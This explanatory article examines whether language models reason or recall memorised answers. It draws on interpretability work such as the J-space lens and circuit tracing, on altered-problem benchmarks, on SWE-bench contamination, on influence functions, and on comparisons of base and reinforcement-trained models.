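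Removing the J-space disturbed most next-token predictions on text resembling pretraining data much less than it disturbed answers to two-step questions. The predictions that suffered often depended on something the text implied, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The model still produced plausible text, but its guesses were more generic.

This finding matters for Sutskever's argument because it suggests that models can predict most ordinary words without this kind of intermediate result. Pretraining may still produce such intermediate results because they help predict a minority of words.

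### Objections to the workspace account

The Jacobian lens finds directions that affect which words a model writes, so it isn't surprising that changing them also changes what the model reports. The experiments on middle steps are more informative because the model doesn't write those steps. The comparison with the rest of the representation also helps show that these directions have a special role.

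The distinction between tasks that need the workspace and tasks that don't is less secure. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind flexible and the second automatic, but they suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. The results also don't fit the distinction neatly. Removing the J-space directions barely affected scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions but greatly reduced them on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself. The researchers say they can't yet predict which tasks will need the workspace.

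The lens also misses many concepts that take several tokens to name, and at some positions the researchers couldn't make sense of the words it produced. It lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a chain of reasoning or simply be associated with one another, so the interventions are much better evidence than the list alone.

The comparison with the brain also has limits. In global workspace theory, signals travel back and forth between brain regions, while in a transformer's forward pass they travel only from earlier layers to later ones. The researchers found a sharp change about a third of the way through the network, where an ambiguous input settles into one of two meanings. They compare this to the sudden "ignition" in the theory, but don't claim that the mechanisms are the same.

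Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to its report, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the neuroscientific theory of the global workspace. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), explains that they exchanged questions with one of Anthropic's researchers while writing it, and that the report changed partly in response. Their review was useful scrutiny but not a separate replication. *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

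### What circuit tracing misses

The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku have different limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and even these graphs show only a small fraction of what happens in the network. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, so we can't use them to estimate how common those mechanisms are.

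The replacement model also differs from the original, so the researchers add correction terms on each prompt to make up the difference, but they can't interpret these terms. They also take the attention patterns directly from Claude without explaining them. In the example about opposites, an important link between "opposite" and "large" works by changing where the model attends, so the graph doesn't capture it properly.

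Interventions reduce these problems but don't remove them. The researchers hold some earlier activations fixed during an intervention, which guarantees that certain effects will match the graph. A change in the final answer is therefore better evidence than a change in another feature. Some edits also have to be unnaturally strong. Making Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite took six times the normal activation of the synonym features. An edit that large shows that a representation can control the answer, but not necessarily that it does at its usual strength.

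### Do base models have the same circuits?

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Claude 4.5 models had all been through post-training, so researchers would need to find the same circuits in base models to show that next-token prediction alone produces them.

The arithmetic results offer the clearest support. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B appear to come from pretraining, because Meta uses that name for its base model and adds "Instruct" for the post-trained version. This is good evidence that pretraining can produce useful partial rules for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the base model chains several results together.

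Gurnee and colleagues compared the workspace in a post-trained Claude model with the workspace in its base model. They gave both models a sentence to copy and told them not to think about something unrelated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but in nearly every trial words for the forbidden concept appeared in the lens for both. The base model could therefore carry information that the next word didn't require.

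The base and post-trained models also differed. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose of the painkiller, the post-trained model's activations produced words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" while it was still processing the message. At the same point, the base model's activations produced "pain", "now" and "feels". Post-training had changed which intermediate information was present, so a result from the post-trained Claude may not hold for its base model.

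Gurnee and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce the workspace, and that the base model relies on it. The first claim is plausible, because the lens finds similar kinds of content in the base model. But they compared the two models only by their lens readings, and the evidence that the workspace affects answers comes from swaps and removals in post-trained models. Repeating the spider and France experiments in a base model would test the second claim directly. If that model's training data were public, researchers could also check whether the data contained the same combinations of facts.

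## Tests on altered problems, training data and base models

Most researchers can't edit the activations of a commercial model such as Claude, so they study it from outside. They can change a familiar problem and see whether the model still solves it, trace an answer back to the training documents that made it more likely, or compare a model before and after post-training. None of these methods shows the steps inside a single forward pass, but each can rule out some explanations of how the model reaches its answers.

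### Addition in base 9

Someone who understands addition can learn to do it in another number base. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 35 + 26 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this idea for 11 tasks. Each altered task needs the same kind of reasoning as the original but changes a condition that most text takes for granted. GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums, in percent, depended heavily on the base and on how many worked examples the prompt contained:

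| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Misunderstanding the instructions explains only a little of the failure. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. Without examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This suggests its skill depended partly on how often each base appeared in its training text.

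But the last row is hard to explain as recitation. Sixteen two-digit sums contain at most 32 of the 81 possible pairs of base-9 digits, so GPT-4 couldn't have copied every column from the examples. It must have adapted something it had learned about addition. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also point out that the altered tasks may be harder than the originals, since base 11, for example, needs an extra digit.

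A model can score low on base-9 addition without having memorised its base-10 answers. If it had last-digit features like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 8 would produce a final 4. That is right for thousands of sums in base 10, but in base 9 the sum ends in 5. The model would fail the altered test even though it computes real intermediate results.

Newer models can have the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took models trained with reinforcement learning and gave them rules that contradict the facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their chains of thought, the models fell back on what they already knew instead of applying the new rule. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for the largest models of 2025.

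### The pull of likely answers

A second kind of test keeps the rule the same but changes how likely the answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, even if the task has only one right answer. They tested this with ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

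Bayes' rule suggests a reason:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right-hand side measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the answer is. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so that the coded text seems to fit the correct sentence only nine times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times more common, the model gives the correct one a probability of less than 1%. A model that could decode perfectly would rule out the wrong sentence however common it was.

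The effect therefore suggests that GPT-4 decoded unreliably and filled the gaps with likely text, which is sensible when predicting text but a bad way to decode a message. In one example, the right answer was a remark that something hadn't been planned from the beginning, and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The result doesn't show whether GPT-4 had a faulty decoding procedure for that cipher or none at all.

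McCoy and colleagues also found that the frequency of the task mattered. GPT-4 did well with a shift of 13 places but poorly with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer in internet text. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder, so a general procedure for multiplying and adding should have handled both.

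Training a model to reason in writing reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports similar tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained this way. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely, another sign that those cases were harder for it.

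### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed for the solution. The score of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, fell from 87% on the original problems to 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95% to 94.9%.

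Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted them and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4% and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models learn to turn every statement into an operation because the problems in their training data rarely contain irrelevant facts. They hypothesise that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

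The evidence from changing only names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. With just 100 original problems, a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could produce many of the smaller drops. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, allowing for differences in problem difficulty, and found significant changes in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the difference was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

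Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that the differences they reported would not be significant under a test that some critics preferred. Długosz and colleagues did not test the problems with irrelevant details, so their reanalysis does not affect the kiwi result.

### What newer models do with altered problems

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic and on a harder kind of change. They had language models rewrite the story of each problem while keeping the numbers and the calculation, so that a plague spreading through a town might become a rumour. Human reviewers checked the results. These are the changes in accuracy compared with the original problems, in percentage points:

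| Model | New names and numbers | New story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −3.3 | −3.9 | −8.0 |
| o3 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −1.7 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |

New names and numbers therefore lower these models' scores only slightly. The larger drops are harder to interpret because the researchers filtered out many rewritten problems on which three other models agreed, treating them as potentially too easy. This filtering would lower a model's score even if rewriting the story had no effect. The average relative drop reached about 28% with the strictest filter, which removed all such problems.

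Distracting details also seem to affect newer models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and found that distracting material in the prompt made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, not in the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts differed from those in the earlier studies, so the scores are not directly comparable.

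How a model learned to write out its reasoning may matter too. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's written solutions, on several equivalent versions of simple word problems. They were more accurate on average than conventional models, but their accuracy varied greatly between versions. The accuracy of o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less.

A model may also score lower on altered problems either because its procedure works less well on them or because it had memorised some of the original answers. Suppose a model has memorised half of the original answers and solves everything else with a procedure that works 90% of the time. It would score 95% on the originals and 90% on the altered versions, and the drop would come entirely from memorisation, since the procedure worked equally well on both. A model's score on altered problems is therefore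 often better evidence about its procedure than the size of the drop.

### When the test is in the training data

Memorised answers are a problem in practice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a popular coding test with 500 tasks. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks its fix with tests that the model can't see. The projects are public, so the bug reports and original fixes can end up in training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

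To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each task trying to draw out what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code.

Such memories could raise scores because many tasks were badly designed. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the bug report. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a new parameter called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its chain of thought that this parameter was added to the software in about version 4.1.

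The model could not have reliably worked out that name by reasoning about the bug report. But it still had to write working code around the name, so its success combined memory with something more general. The audit shows that contamination occurred and probably helped, but not how much of any model's total score came from memory.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that test for flawed tasks also.

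### Which documents help a model answer

If researchers have the training data, they can ask which documents made an answer more likely. The direct way would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, but that is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of document d on an answer ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

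Here g(d) is the direction of weight change that would make the document more probable, and g(answer) is the direction that would make the model's answer more probable. If the two point the same way, training on the document helped to produce the answer. H describes the curvature of the training loss in each direction. Dividing by it reduces the estimated effect in directions where changing the weights would make the model worse at predicting many other texts. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers use an approximation.

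Ruis and colleagues applied this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line between two points.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions mostly depended on different documents. For mathematics, by contrast, a document that helped with one slope question often helped with others that used different numbers. The most influential documents for mathematics often showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or a piece of code, and usually contained neither the final answer nor the results of the intermediate steps.

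The models therefore did more than recall answers. The slope between (2, 3) and (6, 11) is (11 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 2, and a document about two other points can help with this question only by teaching something that carries over to new numbers. But the models didn't have to discover that a slope is a change in height divided by a change in horizontal distance, because people had explained it many times in the training text. Most students also learn the formula from explanations, and we would usually say that a student who applies it correctly to new points is reasoning, though not inventing anything.

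An answer missing from the 2.5-billion-token sample could still have appeared elsewhere in the training data. The answers to the factual questions did turn up in the sample, but that only partly removes the doubt, because a well-known fact may appear in many more documents than the slope between two particular points.

Measuring influence also doesn't show how a model stores what it has learned. Many worked examples could teach it a general procedure, a collection of heuristics, or the habit of writing out the formula before using it. Researchers would still need to examine the activations to distinguish these.

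### What base models can do with many attempts

Most of the models in these tests had been post-trained, but GSM-Symbolic also included a few base models. One of them, Mistral 7B, had eight worked examples in its prompt and wrote out its steps. It scored 48% on the original problems and 41.1% on versions with new names and numbers. It could hardly have memorised the answers to so many newly generated problems, so its pretraining must have taught it something it could apply to new numbers.

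Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then greatly raises scores. The training could teach the model new ways of reasoning or make it more often use methods it learned in pretraining.

One way to investigate is to give the base model more attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

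pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts but never solves the second. With one attempt, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve both problems at least once, so it scores 99.7%, while the trained model scores only 50%.

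Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Across several model families and types of problem, the trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models scored higher when k was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' chains of thought. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning came from their base models and was limited by them. Distillation, however, could teach a model new patterns of reasoning from its teacher.

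If so, pretraining produces much of the reasoning that reinforcement learning brings out. But a high pass@k can also come from luck. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning also counts as a success unless someone checks the reasoning.

Long problems also blur the distinction between adding an ability and bringing out an existing one. If a base model gets each step right 90% of the time and reinforcement learning raises this to 99%, the chance of a perfect solution to a 20-step problem rises from 12% to 82%. For a 100-step problem, it rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. The trained model uses only steps that the base model could already do, yet it can solve problems that the base model would almost never solve.

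### Gains beyond the base model

Other researchers dispute the limit that Yue and colleagues propose. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and reports that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. However, the starting model had already learned from another model's chains of thought, so it was not a base model. The result is evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but it doesn't show how far a model can get with pretraining alone.

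*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. The order might matter because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. If a model has a one in a million chance of solving a problem, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Practice on easier problems may raise the chance enough for some attempts to succeed. On this view, the limit that Yue and colleagues found could come partly from the training methods they tested.

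### Self-correction before post-training

Some habits that people associate with reasoning models also appear before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a 2025 paper from the company Essential AI, put deliberate mistakes in chains of thought and tested whether models could still reach the right answer. For 226 − 68, such a chain might begin with "226 − 60 = 176" instead of 166. Continuing from there gives 168, but a model that corrects the mistake can still reach 158. This ability appeared early in pretraining and improved as training continued. OLMo-2 7B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, showed some self-correction on all six of the paper's tasks.

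Next-token prediction could plausibly teach a model to correct mistakes, since people correct themselves in forum posts and textbooks warn about common mistakes. But a model might also recover by ignoring the planted step and solving the problem again. Modern pretraining data can also include a large share of reasoning material, so a base model's skill may not come from ordinary web text.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by steering a base model. The researchers identified kinds of reasoning step in thinking models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They then pushed the base model's activations towards the appropriate kind of step at the appropriate moment, without changing its weights. In the best case, steering only 12% of the tokens closed 91% of the performance gap between the base model and the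 thinking model.

This experiment is better evidence than pass@k that the base model can already carry out the individual steps, because it doesn't depend on a lucky success among hundreds of attempts. But the title may understate what the base model lacks. In the experiment, the trained model decided when to check a result or abandon an approach, and those decisions are a large part of solving a hard problem.

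### Why frontier scores can't settle the question

The most capable current systems solve much harder problems than any in GSM8K, so it is hard to argue that language models can only recite. But this doesn't show how much of their ability comes from next-token prediction, because developers have also trained them heavily on graded problems, sometimes with the tests in mind, as Sutskever complained in 2025.

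These systems also usually write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a model that solves a problem in 100 written steps doesn't need to combine more than a few of them in any single pass. A system that names the murderer in Sutskever's detective novel after writing pages of analysis has not done the silent reasoning that his example requires.

Failures are just as hard to attribute. Post-training can make a model worse at some tasks, and a model that subtracts the small kiwis may have learned to do so at any stage of its training. Mistral 7B's 41.1% on altered school problems is therefore more informative about next-token prediction than a frontier system's near-perfect score, even though Mistral also wrote out its steps.
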